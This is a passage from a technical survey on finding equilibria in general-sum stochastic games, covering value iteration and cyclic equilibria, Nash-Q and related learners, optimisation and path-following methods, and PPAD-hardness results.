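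*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) presents a general version in which the extra reward is any number $x$ between −1 and 7/4. Player 2's equilibrium probability is then $5/12 + x/3$, so infinitely many games share one table of action values but require different strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game in their class with no pure stationary equilibrium has a counterpart with the same action values but different equilibrium strategies. Any procedure that computes strategies from action values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong for at least one of them, even if the values are exact.

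Despite the theorem, someone who also knew the state values could solve for $q$, because player 2's possession is worth 16/3 to player 1 in the original game and 14/3 in the altered one. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it.

### Cyclic equilibria

In the ball game, value iteration starting from zero proceeds as follows. The last two columns give each player's value when holding the ball:

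| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | keeps | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | sends | keeps | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | sends | sends | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| 4 | keeps | sends | 3.95 | 3.23 |
| 5 | keeps | keeps | 3.96 | 3.43 |
| 6 | keeps | keeps | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| 7 | sends | keeps | 5.18 | 3.68 |

From round 2 on, the choices repeat every five rounds, and the values approach a cycle of the same length. Selecting equilibria differently would not prevent this, because the acting player is never indifferent, so each stage game has only one equilibrium.

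The cycle itself becomes a kind of solution if the players go through it in reverse order, because the choices in each round are best replies when the choices of the round before come next. Both players would keep the ball for two steps, then only player 2 would send it, then both would, then only player 1 would, and the cycle repeats. Neither player gains by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a sequence a cyclic equilibrium. Each player follows a time-dependent Markov strategy, which requires a shared clock but no threats or memory of past moves. In the ball game, holding the ball is worth between 5.19 and 6.82 to player 1 and between 4.28 and 4.71 to player 2, depending on the clock, compared with 4 for each player in the stationary equilibrium.

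Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration finds a cyclic equilibrium from any starting guess in every game of this two-state class, provided that it picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For other games the guarantee is weaker. If the current values are within $\varepsilon$ of those from $k$ rounds earlier, the last $k$ strategies in reverse order form a cycle from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma^k)$ by deviating. Values are bounded, so a near-repeat must eventually occur, but this argument alone allows a very long wait. With two players, ten states and values between 0 and 396, there are roughly $10^{52}$ combinations of values that all differ from one another by at least 1 for some player in some state.

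In experiments the cycles were short. Zinkevich and colleagues generated random games with rewards from 0 to 99, no chance moves and $\gamma = 0.75$, and ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds. In turn-based games with two to five states, it reached a cycle of at most 100 steps 99.99% of the time, counting stationary equilibria as cycles of length one. Of the games where it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no pure one, and in the rest value iteration failed to find it. Value iteration did worse when players moved simultaneously. With ten states and three actions per player, there were 26% of games in which none of the eight update rules converged to a stationary equilibrium. The rule that maximises total payoff still reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of all games of this size.

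Game theorists already knew of cyclic equilibria. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. Fink's theorem guarantees a stationary equilibrium when rewards are discounted, but finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game.

### Nash-Q and its two conditions

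Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman introduced in 1998, applies the same backup to observed transitions. Each agent keeps action values for every player. After the players choose $a$ at $s$, receive rewards $r_i$ and move to $s'$, the agent updates

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma V_i(s')\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $V_i(s')$ is player $i$'s payoff in an equilibrium of the stage game that the current estimates define at $s'$. An agent therefore has to observe everyone's actions and rewards, and all agents must pick the same equilibrium.

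The original convergence proof required every stage game that arises during learning, and every stage game at the solution, to have one of two special equilibria:

- a global optimum, which gives every player the highest payoff available anywhere in the stage game
- a saddle point, at which no player is worse off if the other deviates

Bowling found that even this was not enough. In his pair of stage games, the left one has a saddle point and the right one has a global optimum, a combination the proof had not covered. Requiring the same kind of equilibrium in every stage game repairs the proof. Each player's value is then the largest entry in their own payoff table if the equilibria are global optima, or the minimax value of that table if they are saddle points. Neither value can change by more than the largest change in an entry, so the contraction argument works again.

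These conditions are hard to meet. In a stage game with three actions per player and independent random payoffs, a global optimum exists with probability 1/9 and a saddle point with probability only 1/100, and the repaired proof needs the same kind of point at every state in every round. One also cannot check the conditions in advance, because values that meet them now may not meet them after the next update, and the kind of point required depends on the unknown solution. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as the algorithm's largest difficulty.

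Nash-Q can converge even when the conditions that guarantee its convergence don't hold. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, tested it on two grid games whose stage games violated those conditions during learning. It always converged in the first game, where all equilibria share the same action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three different sets of equilibrium action values.

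### Friend-or-Foe Q and Correlated-Q

Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001) avoids choosing between equilibria by having each agent classify the other in advance as a friend or a foe. Against a friend, the agent backs up the largest entry in its own payoff table, as if the other player will help reach it. Against a foe, it backs up the minimax value. Both updates are contractions, so the algorithm always converges, and it needs no information about the other player's rewards. If the game has an equilibrium made up of global optima, the friend rule finds its values, and the foe rule does the same for an equilibrium made up of saddle points.

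In other games, a rule that treats the other player as a friend or a foe may converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium. If both players in the ball game treat each other as friends, player 1 sends the ball and expects a payoff of 9, assuming player 2 will keep it. But player 2 also sends it, expecting to get it straight back, so player 1 earns 0. If they treat each other as foes, both keep the ball, and player 1 gets 4 although sending would have earned 9. Zinkevich and colleagues report that in all their games without a pure stationary equilibrium, both rules converge to strategies that form neither a stationary nor a cyclic equilibrium.

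Correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Hall introduced in 2003, backs up the value of a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because its defining conditions are linear. It can also remove some of the jumps. In the left-or-right game above, a shared signal could tell both players to go left or both to go right, with the probability of right rising smoothly as $t$ increases. But the usual versions pick an extreme point, such as the equilibrium with the highest total payoff or the one that is best for the worst-off player.

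*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) proves that certain versions of the algorithm converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoffs. In its experiments, the algorithm also learned correlated equilibria on a standard set of general-sum test games. It has no such guarantee for general-sum games as a class, and it fails in the ball game. Only one player acts at each state there, so a shared signal has no simultaneous choices to coordinate, and Correlated-Q and Nash-Q both reduce to picking the acting player's best action.

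### Backward induction over a finite horizon

The same backup works if the game has a fixed last step. The stage games at that step contain only immediate rewards, so one can solve them directly. Their equilibrium payoffs become the continuation values for the stage games one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The method doesn't rely on convergence, because each continuation value is final before the calculation uses it. A game with 1,000 states and 100 steps requires solving 100,000 stage games, once each.

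The result is a Nash equilibrium in time-dependent Markov strategies. No player can gain by deviating at a single step, because the strategies at that step form an equilibrium of a stage game with the correct continuation values. Deviating at several steps doesn't help either, because the last deviation gains nothing and can be dropped, then the one before it, and so on. The argument applies from every state and time, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning it remains an equilibrium even after a player makes a mistake.

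As in zero-sum games, value iteration from zero performs this calculation. In the ball game, the strategies from the first seven rounds, played in reverse order, are an exact equilibrium of the seven-step game. The opening moves keep changing as the horizon grows, so no stationary strategy emerges, but players who can choose their moves by time step don't need one. With a horizon of 20 steps, whatever happens afterward is worth at most $12 \times 0.75^{20}$, or about 0.04, to either player. The 20-step strategies, followed by any moves, therefore form an equilibrium of the infinite game to within 0.04.

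If a stage game has several equilibria, backward induction also needs a rule for choosing one, and all players must use the same rule. The choice at a late step changes the stage games at every earlier step, so players must make it before they compute the earlier values. Bowling and Veloso note that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, ten narrow roads, each with a keep-left and a keep-right convention, have 1,024 combinations.

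### What small estimation errors can do

A learner has only estimates of the stage games, and a small error may change which equilibrium the rule selects. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study when this matters in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, where they call the rule a selector and treat the time step as part of the state. Their convergence result requires the selected payoffs to be continuous at the true stage games, meaning that a vanishing error in a stage game causes only a vanishing error in the payoffs of the equilibrium selected there. Under this condition, they prove that if Nash-Q keeps updating every reachable state and joint action with suitable step sizes, its values converge almost surely to those of backward induction and exploitability goes to zero.

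This requirement is much weaker than Nash-Q's original conditions. It applies only to the stage games at the solution, not to all those that arise during learning, and it holds automatically if all equilibria of each such game have the same payoffs. The selector may even keep switching between equilibria with equal payoffs, in which case the values converge but the strategies might not.

Ties can break the condition. Suppose a later stage game has two equilibria, paying (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the selector picks the one with the higher total. The true totals are equal, so the choice depends on sampling noise. If each equilibrium comes up half the time, player 1's estimate of the value of continuing to that state averages 1.5, so player 1 continues even if stopping would pay 1.4. Whenever the selector then settles on (1, 2), player 1 gets 1 and would have gained 0.4 by stopping. More data does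 not reduce this loss.

Exact ties are unusual when payoffs are arbitrary but common in symmetric games. Near-ties satisfy the condition but can take many samples to resolve. If the totals differ by 0.001 and the noise in each sample is around 1, the selector needs on the order of a million samples before it reliably picks the same equilibrium.

In experiments by Adalat and colleagues, Nash-Q reached the 96-hour limit on seven of eight tasks, including pursuit and harvesting games on grids, before these problems could matter. It finished only a repeated stag hunt with two players and two actions each.

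## Equilibrium as a constrained optimisation problem

Value iteration picks an equilibrium of each stage game and relies on the value estimates converging. An alternative is to treat all values and strategies as unknowns in a single optimisation problem, with constraints that rule out profitable deviations. This problem is a linear program when there is one player, and solvers handle it reliably. With several players it is usually nonlinear, and a solver can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

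### One player

The linear program for a Markov decision process is

$$\min_v \sum_s v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The true values meet every constraint, with equality for the best action at each state, and no other feasible $v$ is lower at any state. If value iteration starts from a feasible $v$, the constraints ensure that the first round doesn't raise the value of any state. Later rounds can't raise it either, because lowering the values used in an update never raises the result. The rounds converge to the true values, so $v$ must be at least as high as the true values at every state.

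When the thrower in hide-or-run decides by coin toss and $\gamma = 1/2$, hiding gives the runner the constraint $v \ge \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 v$, and running gives $v \ge \tfrac12$. The smallest $v$ that satisfies both is 2/3, the value that policy iteration found.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables are the expected discounted number of times the player takes each action in each state. In the example, this number is 4/3 for a runner who always hides, and hiding earns 1/2 on average each time, which again gives 2/3. The player's strategy therefore comes from the dual solution, while the original program gives the values.

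### Two players with one controlling the transitions

In a zero-sum game, add player 2's action probabilities $y(s,b)$ to the unknowns and require that no action of player 1 beat the stated value:

$$v(s) \ge \sum_b y(s,b)\left[r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s')\right] \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Minimising $\sum_s v(s)$ then gives the value of the game and an optimal strategy for player 2. The difficulty is that $y$ multiplies $v$, and both are unknown. But if only player 1's actions affect the transitions, $P$ doesn't depend on $b$. Since the probabilities $y(s,b)$ add up to 1, the constraint becomes

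$$v(s) \ge \sum_b y(s,b)\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

which is linear. If player 2 controls the transitions, the same argument works with the roles swapped.

Suppose, for example, that the thrower has unlimited snowballs, so play continues whenever the runner hides. Each throw at a hidden runner earns the runner 1/2, the other payoffs stay the same, and $\gamma = 1/2$. If the thrower throws with probability $q$, the constraint for hiding is $v \ge \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 v$, which simplifies to $v \ge q$, and the constraint for running is $v \ge 1-q$. The smallest $v$ that satisfies both is 1/2, at $q = 1/2$, so the game is worth 1/2. In the dual solution, the runner hides with probability 2/3.

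In the original hide-or-run, a throw also ends the game, so both players affect the transitions. The constraint for hiding is then $v \ge q + \tfrac12(1-q)v$, which contains the product $qv$. No change of variables can turn this problem into a linear program with rational data, because such a program has a rational optimal value and this game has value $2-\sqrt2$.

In turn-based games, linear constraints can require $v(s)$ to be at least as large as every option at player 1's states and at most as large as every option at player 2's. But minimising the sum of the values would push those at player 2's states down without limit, and maximising it would push those at player 1's states up without limit. If one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces a Markov decision process and the linear program works again. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite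 Programming*, review attempts to handle both players at once. Condon wrote turn-based reachability games as quadratic programs in 1993, but these are non-convex. Schewe replaced each maximum with $\log_b(b^{x_1} + \dots + b^{x_k})$ for a very large $b$. This gives a linear program for games without chance moves, but its coefficients are too long to write out efficiently.

Bodirsky and colleagues extend Schewe's idea to games with chance moves and find short descriptions for the huge coefficients. The result is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. This translation takes polynomial time, but when they wrote, it was an open question whether one can always decide in polynomial time if a semidefinite program has a solution.

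### Strongly polynomial linear programming

Linear programs have been solvable in polynomial time since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the guarantee was only weakly polynomial. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, this means that when the data have more digits, each arithmetic operation takes longer and the allowed number of operations also grows. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids that growth in the number of operations. In February 2026, Natura's *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* still described finding one as a way to resolve Smale's 9th problem, part of a list of major open questions in mathematics. Kalai reports that OpenAI published such an algorithm on November 24, 2026.

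For Markov decision processes, the algorithm removes a restriction on the discount factor. Earlier work cited by Asadi and colleagues had shown that policy iteration and the simplex method are strongly polynomial at a fixed discount factor, but results for any discount factor applied only to games without chance moves. The new algorithm covers Markov decision processes with chance moves at any discount factor, because every discounted Markov decision process is a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint per state and action. It also covers zero-sum games in which one player controls the transitions.

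A strongly polynomial linear programming algorithm changes much less for other games. It lets value iteration solve each stage game exactly in a number of operations that doesn't depend on how many digits the data has, but value iteration still needs as many rounds as before. Games in which both players control the transitions remain nonlinear. For turn-based games without chance moves, Lu and colleagues get a strongly polynomial bound without such an algorithm. Their method replaces the numbers in a subproblem with short integers that preserve the outcome of every comparison it needs. It then runs ordinary linear programming on these integers and transfers the answer back to the original numbers.

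OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so no simplex method that moves along the edges of the feasible region can run in polynomial time on every linear program. Switching one action at a time in a Markov decision process is such a method, but the fixed-discount result still holds because it concerns a special class of linear programs.

### The nonlinear program for general-sum games

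For general-sum games, Filar and co-authors published a nonlinear program in 1991. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use the two-player version from a later book by Filar and Vrieze. The unknowns are a strategy $\pi_i$ and a value $v_i(s)$ at every state for each player. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be what player $i$ expects from action $a$ if the other players follow $\pi$ now and the next state $s'$ is worth $v_i(s')$. The program is

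$$\min_{v,\pi} \ \sum_i \sum_s \left(v_i(s) - \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(s) \ge Q_i(s,a) \ \text{ for every } i, s, a,$$

where each $\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ must also be a probability distribution. The term in brackets is the slack of player $i$ at state $s$, written $d_i(s)$. It measures how far the player's own mix falls short of the stated value. The constraints ensure that no action beats the stated value, so slack is never negative.

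Both parts of the program are necessary. Prasad and Bhatnagar point out that without the constraints, any strategies can have zero slack, because one can set $v_i$ to what those strategies earn.

The constraints allow zero total slack exactly when $\pi$ is a stationary Nash equilibrium. With the other players' strategies fixed, the constraints on $v_i$ are those of the linear program for player $i$'s Markov decision process, so $v_i$ is at least player $i$'s best-response value at every state. If the slack is also zero, $v_i$ satisfies the equations that define what player $i$ earns under $\pi$. Those equations have only one solution, so player $i$ earns $v_i$, which is at least as much as a best response would earn. Conversely, if $\pi$ is an equilibrium and each $v_i$ is what player $i$ earns, then each strategy is a best response, so no action gives player $i$ more than $v_i$. The constraints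 therefore hold, and the slack is zero.

A solver usually stops with a little slack left. The definition of slack gives

$$v_i = r_i^{\pi} + \gamma P^{\pi} v_i + d_i,$$

where $r_i^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are the expected rewards and transition probabilities under $\pi$. Subtracting the corresponding equation for the true payoff $V_i^\pi$, which has no $d_i$, leaves

$$v_i - V_i^\pi = d_i + \gamma P^\pi d_i + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 d_i + \cdots.$$

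Multiplying $d_i$ by transition probabilities only averages its entries. If the total slack is $\varepsilon$, no entry of the $t$-th term exceeds $\gamma^t \varepsilon$, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Since $v_i$ is at least the best-response value, player $i$ can't gain more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating, whatever the starting state. The same bound holds for the sum of all players' gains, because $\varepsilon$ already includes every player's slack. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound guarantees exploitability of at most 0.01 only if the total slack is at most 0.0001.

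If $\gamma = 1/2$ and both players in hide-or-run choose their actions by coin toss, the runner's lowest feasible value is 2/3, with slack 1/12, and the thrower's is $-1/2$, with slack 1/16. The total slack is 7/48, so exploitability is at most 7/24, or about 0.29. The actual exploitability is 1/6, since the runner could gain 2/21 and the thrower 1/14.

### Local minima that are not equilibria

The objective multiplies the players' probabilities by each other and by the values, so the problem is non-convex. Gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum, but Prasad and Bhatnagar note that only a global minimum is an equilibrium.

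This can fail even in a very easy game. Suppose that two players each choose to stay or go, once, and the game ends. Staying pays 0. Going pays 1 if the other player stays and 3 if the other player goes. Each player does better by going, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go. If they go with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and the values are as low as the constraints allow, the total slack is

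$$(1-p)(1+2q) + (1-q)(1+2p) = 2 + p + q - 4pq.$$

The objective is zero at the equilibrium, $p = q = 1$. It is 2 when both players stay, and it rises if either or both start to go with small probability. If player 1 starts to go, player 1's slack falls at rate 1, but player 2's slack rises at rate 2 because player 2 now loses more by staying. Both players staying is therefore a local minimum of the program, although each is choosing the worse action.

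Gradient descent on this function ends at the wrong point whenever it starts with $p + q$ below 1/2, which happens for one in eight random starting points. If a game has 50 separate states like this one, descent from a random start finds the equilibrium at all of them only about 0.13% of the time. A solver can detect the failure because the total slack is well above zero, but restarting from another random point quickly becomes impractical as the number of such states grows.

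The problem does not arise in one-shot zero-sum games because the products of the two players' probabilities cancel in the total slack, leaving the usual linear program for a matrix game.

In simulations by Prasad and Bhatnagar, gradient descent reached a Nash equilibrium of a two-player terrain exploration game. They also discuss an older formulation by Breton and co-authors with linear constraints. Its objective is still nonlinear and may not be convex, so descent has no general guarantee there either.

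### First-order conditions and a learning algorithm

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the usual test for a local minimum under constraints. They require, roughly, that no small feasible change reduce the objective at a first-order rate. The point where both players stay passes this test, so the KKT conditions alone can't identify an equilibrium.

Since each player's probabilities add up to 1, the total slack can also be written as

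$$\sum_i \sum_s \sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\bigl(v_i(s) - Q_i(s,a)\bigr).$$

Every term is non-negative when the constraints hold, so the total is zero exactly when each action either has probability zero or attains the stated value. When both players stay in the example, each plays with probability 1 an action that falls 1 short of the stated value, so the total is not zero.

Prasad and Bhatnagar split the program into sub-problems and derived KKT conditions for those instead. For two players, a point that meets the new conditions is a Nash equilibrium, but the proof also assumes linear independence in each sub-problem. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) replaces these conditions with simpler ones that work for any number of players and don't need this assumption.

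The learning algorithm based on these conditions is an actor-critic method. Its critic estimates what the current strategies earn, and its actor gradually changes them to remove the remaining shortfalls. Treating the shortfalls separately helps in the stay-or-go game. If each player reduces only their own shortfall, both immediately start to go more often, and they reach the equilibrium from any starting point.

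In other games, reducing each player's slack separately may not converge. In matching pennies, whenever one player moves towards a better reply, the other player's current strategy becomes a worse one, so simple gradient updates circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it. Separate updates avoid the problem that descent on the total slack can stop at points that are not equilibria, but they lose that method's guarantee of steadily reducing a single quantity.

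### Path following

Another way to avoid bad local minima is to start from a game that is easy to solve and gradually change it into the real one, following its equilibrium along the way. This gradual change is called a homotopy. Prasad and Bhatnagar describe the 2004 method of Herings and Peeters, which begins with one independent Markov decision process per player and ends with the full game.

Each player starts with a fixed guess, called the prior, about how the others play. At stage $t$, players plan as if the others follow the prior with probability $1-t$ and their current strategies with probability $t$. At $t = 0$, no player's plan depends on the others' current strategies, so each player solves a separate decision process. At $t = 1$, the prior has no effect, and the solution is an equilibrium of the original game.

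Suppose that in hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, each player's prior is that the other tosses a coin. The path has three parts:

1. At $t = 0$ the runner always hides and the thrower always throws. This remains the solution until $t$ reaches about 0.172.
2. At that point, the thrower expects the runner to hide with probability 0.586 and is indifferent between throwing and waiting. The thrower's probability of waiting rises from 0 to 1 while $t$ stays the same.
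3. The runner is now indifferent too. As $t$ rises to 1, the probabilities of hiding and waiting both fall along $0.5 + 0.0858/t$, from 1 to 0.586, which is the equilibrium.

A program that raised $t$ in small steps would have to jump across the second part. In other games the path can double back, so $t$ must fall for a while before it rises again. Path-following programs therefore treat $t$ as one more unknown and measure progress by distance along the path. Each step moves a short way along the path's tangent and then uses Newton's method to return to the path. Herings and Peeters also change the variables so that the path has no sharp corners, which makes it easier to follow with standard software.

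Eibelshäuser and Poensgen proposed a version in 2019 that makes the path smooth by letting players make mistakes. Player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q_i(s,a)}$, a rule called logit choice, where $Q_i$ uses the values that the players' own strategies earn. At $\lambda = 0$ everyone chooses uniformly at random. As $\lambda$ grows, worse actions become rarer. For hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, the path passes through these points:

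| $\lambda$ | Runner hides | Thrower waits | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.483 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.601 | 0.562 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| limit | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0 |

The thrower at first waits less often, although the equilibrium requires waiting more often. This is because throwing is the better action against a runner who chooses each action with equal probability. Waiting becomes attractive only once the runner hides more often.

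One can calculate in advance how far to follow the logit path. With $m$ actions, the expected payoff from logit choice falls short of the best action's payoff by at most $\ln m/\lambda$ at each state, so no player can gain more than $\ln m/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$ over the whole game by deviating. Bringing this bound below 0.01 with ten actions and $\gamma = 0.99$ requires a $\lambda$ of about 23,000 if rewards are on a scale of 1. Newton's method would often fail if it started from scratch at such a large $\lambda$, but following the path gives it a good starting point.

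For almost all games, the path from the starting point leads to a stationary equilibrium. Exceptions, such as games where paths meet and branch, require exact coincidences in the payoffs that a tiny random change removes. The prior or starting point can affect which equilibrium the path reaches.

### How large a game these methods can solve

The convergence guarantee for path following doesn't limit the path's length or how many times it turns. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial bound for all games is unlikely.

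The work per step also grows quickly. With $N$ players, $S$ states and $m$ actions per player, there are $NS(m+1)$ unknown values and probabilities. Two players with ten states and three actions have 80 unknowns, and solving a linear system of that size takes on the order of half a million operations. With 1,000 states and ten actions there are 22,000 unknowns, and each Newton correction takes about ten trillion operations. Solvers can reduce this work if each state leads to only a few others. Prasad and Bhatnagar judge Herings and Peeters' method to be similar in complexity to gradient descent on the nonlinear program. They also describe an approach by Mac Dermed and Isbell, based on linear programs with several objectives, that requires exponentially growing computation and is practical only for a few tens of states.

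Checking a candidate equilibrium takes much less computation than finding one. If the other players' strategies are fixed, a single linear program finds a player's best response, so solving one program per player gives the exact exploitability of the strategies a solver returns. A two-player game with 1,000 states and ten actions per player in each state requires two programs, each with 1,000 variables and 10,000 constraints.

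## The computational hardness of general-sum equilibria

None of the methods so far finds a stationary equilibrium of every general-sum game in polynomial time. Value iteration can cycle, gradient descent can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, and path following may have to trace an extremely long path. The difficulty seems to lie in the problem itself. Finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

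### The end-of-the-line problem

Papadimitriou defined PPAD through a problem about a graph with $2^n$ vertices, one for each string of $n$ bits. That is too many to list, so two small circuits describe the arrows between them. For each vertex, circuit $S$ outputs a candidate successor and circuit $P$ outputs a candidate predecessor. There is an arrow from $u$ to $v$ exactly when $S(u) = v$ and $P(v) = u$. Every vertex therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The all-zeros vertex has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a path. The task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

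Such a vertex must exist because the graph is finite and the path from the all-zeros vertex can't return to an earlier vertex, which would then have one incoming arrow too many. Checking a proposed answer takes only a few evaluations of the circuits, but following the path from its start can take nearly $2^n$ steps. At $n = 100$, a computer that follows a billion arrows per second could need 40 trillion years.

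A problem is in PPAD if it can be translated into the end-of-the-line problem in polynomial time. It is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD can also be translated into it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give one for all of them. No one has proved that such an algorithm can't exist. Deng and colleagues point out that these problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply NP = coNP. This argument relies on the guarantee that a solution exists. A stochastic game may have no pure Nash equilibrium, and they cite a result that deciding whether it has one is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory).

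### Why learning doesn't avoid the problem

Suppose a learning algorithm reached an approximate stationary equilibrium in every game after polynomially many steps, with polynomial computation per step. Anyone with the full model could then simulate the game with one learner per player and take the learners' final strategies as the solution. This procedure would solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, possibly using randomisation. The argument holds whatever the learners observe and whether or not they coordinate.

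More data doesn't help either. With a simulator, a learner can estimate the rewards and transitions accurately from a moderate number of samples, but it must then solve the estimated game, which is computationally hard. The argument doesn't rule out learners that are fast in particular games, or that converge in every game but sometimes take exponentially long.

### Simultaneous moves

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum stochastic game with simultaneous moves is PPAD-hard, because a game with one state and $\gamma = 0$ is a one-shot game, for which the problem is PPAD-complete even with two players. It was more difficult to determine whether many states and an infinite horizon make the problem even harder.

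Under Deng and colleagues' theorem, finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The theorem allows an error of $1/L$, where $L$ is a binary number in the input, so a short input can specify an error of $10^{-100}$. The proof uses a function that shifts each player's probabilities toward actions that would earn more, and whose fixed points are exactly the stationary equilibria. In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) report that they could not verify a step in the argument that approximate fixed points give approximate equilibria. They give two proofs of their own, which require $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$ to be at most polynomial in the number of actions, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

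The step is delicate because a player's payoff is not linear in a stationary strategy. In hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, against a thrower who chooses by tossing a coin, always hiding earns 2/3 and always running earns 1/2. Choosing between them by tossing a coin at each turn earns 4/7, slightly less than the 7/12 that a linear payoff would give. Jin and colleagues prove that if a player shifts probability at a single state from one mix of actions to another, the payoff moves in one direction, at a rate bounded above and below. This is close enough to linear for one of their proofs.

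### Taking turns

The one-state argument fails in turn-based games, because only one player would have a choice. But Jin and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard at any fixed discount factor from 1/2 upward. Their construction needs many players, but each controls only one state and receives non-zero rewards in at most four. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves hardness with just two players, $\gamma = 1/2$ and a constant error. Two-player one-shot games are easier at constant error, because a known algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasipolynomial time.

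These theorems also cover coarse correlated equilibrium. In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, the current state determines a joint distribution over actions, and the players draw from it afresh at every step. In a turn-based game, only one player acts at each state, so that distribution is the player's own mixed strategy. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria of turn-based games are therefore the same as stationary Nash equilibria, and equally hard to find. In a one-shot game, by contrast, a single linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium.

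### How a game can encode a circuit

Daskalakis and colleagues start from another PPAD-complete problem, the generalised circuit. Every node of the circuit holds a number between 0 and 1, and gates impose rules such as "this node equals that one" or "this node is 1 if the first input is smaller than the second". Each rule need only hold to within a small constant. A node may depend on itself through a cycle, so the nodes can't always be computed in order as they could in an ordinary circuit. A valid assignment always exists, but it may be hard to find.

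The game has a state for each node, where player 1 chooses between actions 0 and 1. The probability of action 1 represents the node's number. To copy the number $x$ at an input state to an output state, the construction adds a helper state that player 2 controls:

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output (player 1 chooses) | play moves to the helper | the game ends |
| Helper (player 2 chooses) | play moves to the input, player 1 loses 1 | play moves to the output, player 1 earns 1 |

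Player 2 earns 1 whenever player 1 chooses action 1 at the input or the output. Let $y$ be the probability of action 1 at the output. For now, we ignore payoffs further ahead.

1. If $y > x$, player 2 prefers to move from the helper to the output. Player 1 then earns 1 at the helper, so player 1 always chooses action 0 at the output. This makes $y = 0$, which contradicts $y > x$.
2. If $y < x$, player 2 prefers to move to the input. Player 1 then loses 1 at the helper and avoids it by always choosing action 1. This makes $y = 1$, which contradicts $y < x$.
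3. So $y = x$ in every stationary equilibrium.

Later payoffs change this only slightly if the discount factor is small. At $\gamma = 0.01$, with rewards between $-1$ and $1$, $y$ differs from $x$ by at most about 0.02. A game with $\gamma = 1/2$ has the same effective discount factor if it ends with probability 0.98 at every step.

Varying the rewards and destinations gives gates that add, multiply by a constant or compare. One gate's output can be the next gate's input. In a stationary equilibrium, every gate holds approximately, so player 1's probabilities solve the circuit.

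With only two players, gates can conflict because a node that feeds two gates may need a different payoff to player 2 for each. Five players are enough to avoid this, and Daskalakis and colleagues get down to two by first rewriting the circuit so that the payoffs agree. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a much shorter proof. It starts from a simpler hard problem, introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2022), whose gates fit together directly in a two-player game.

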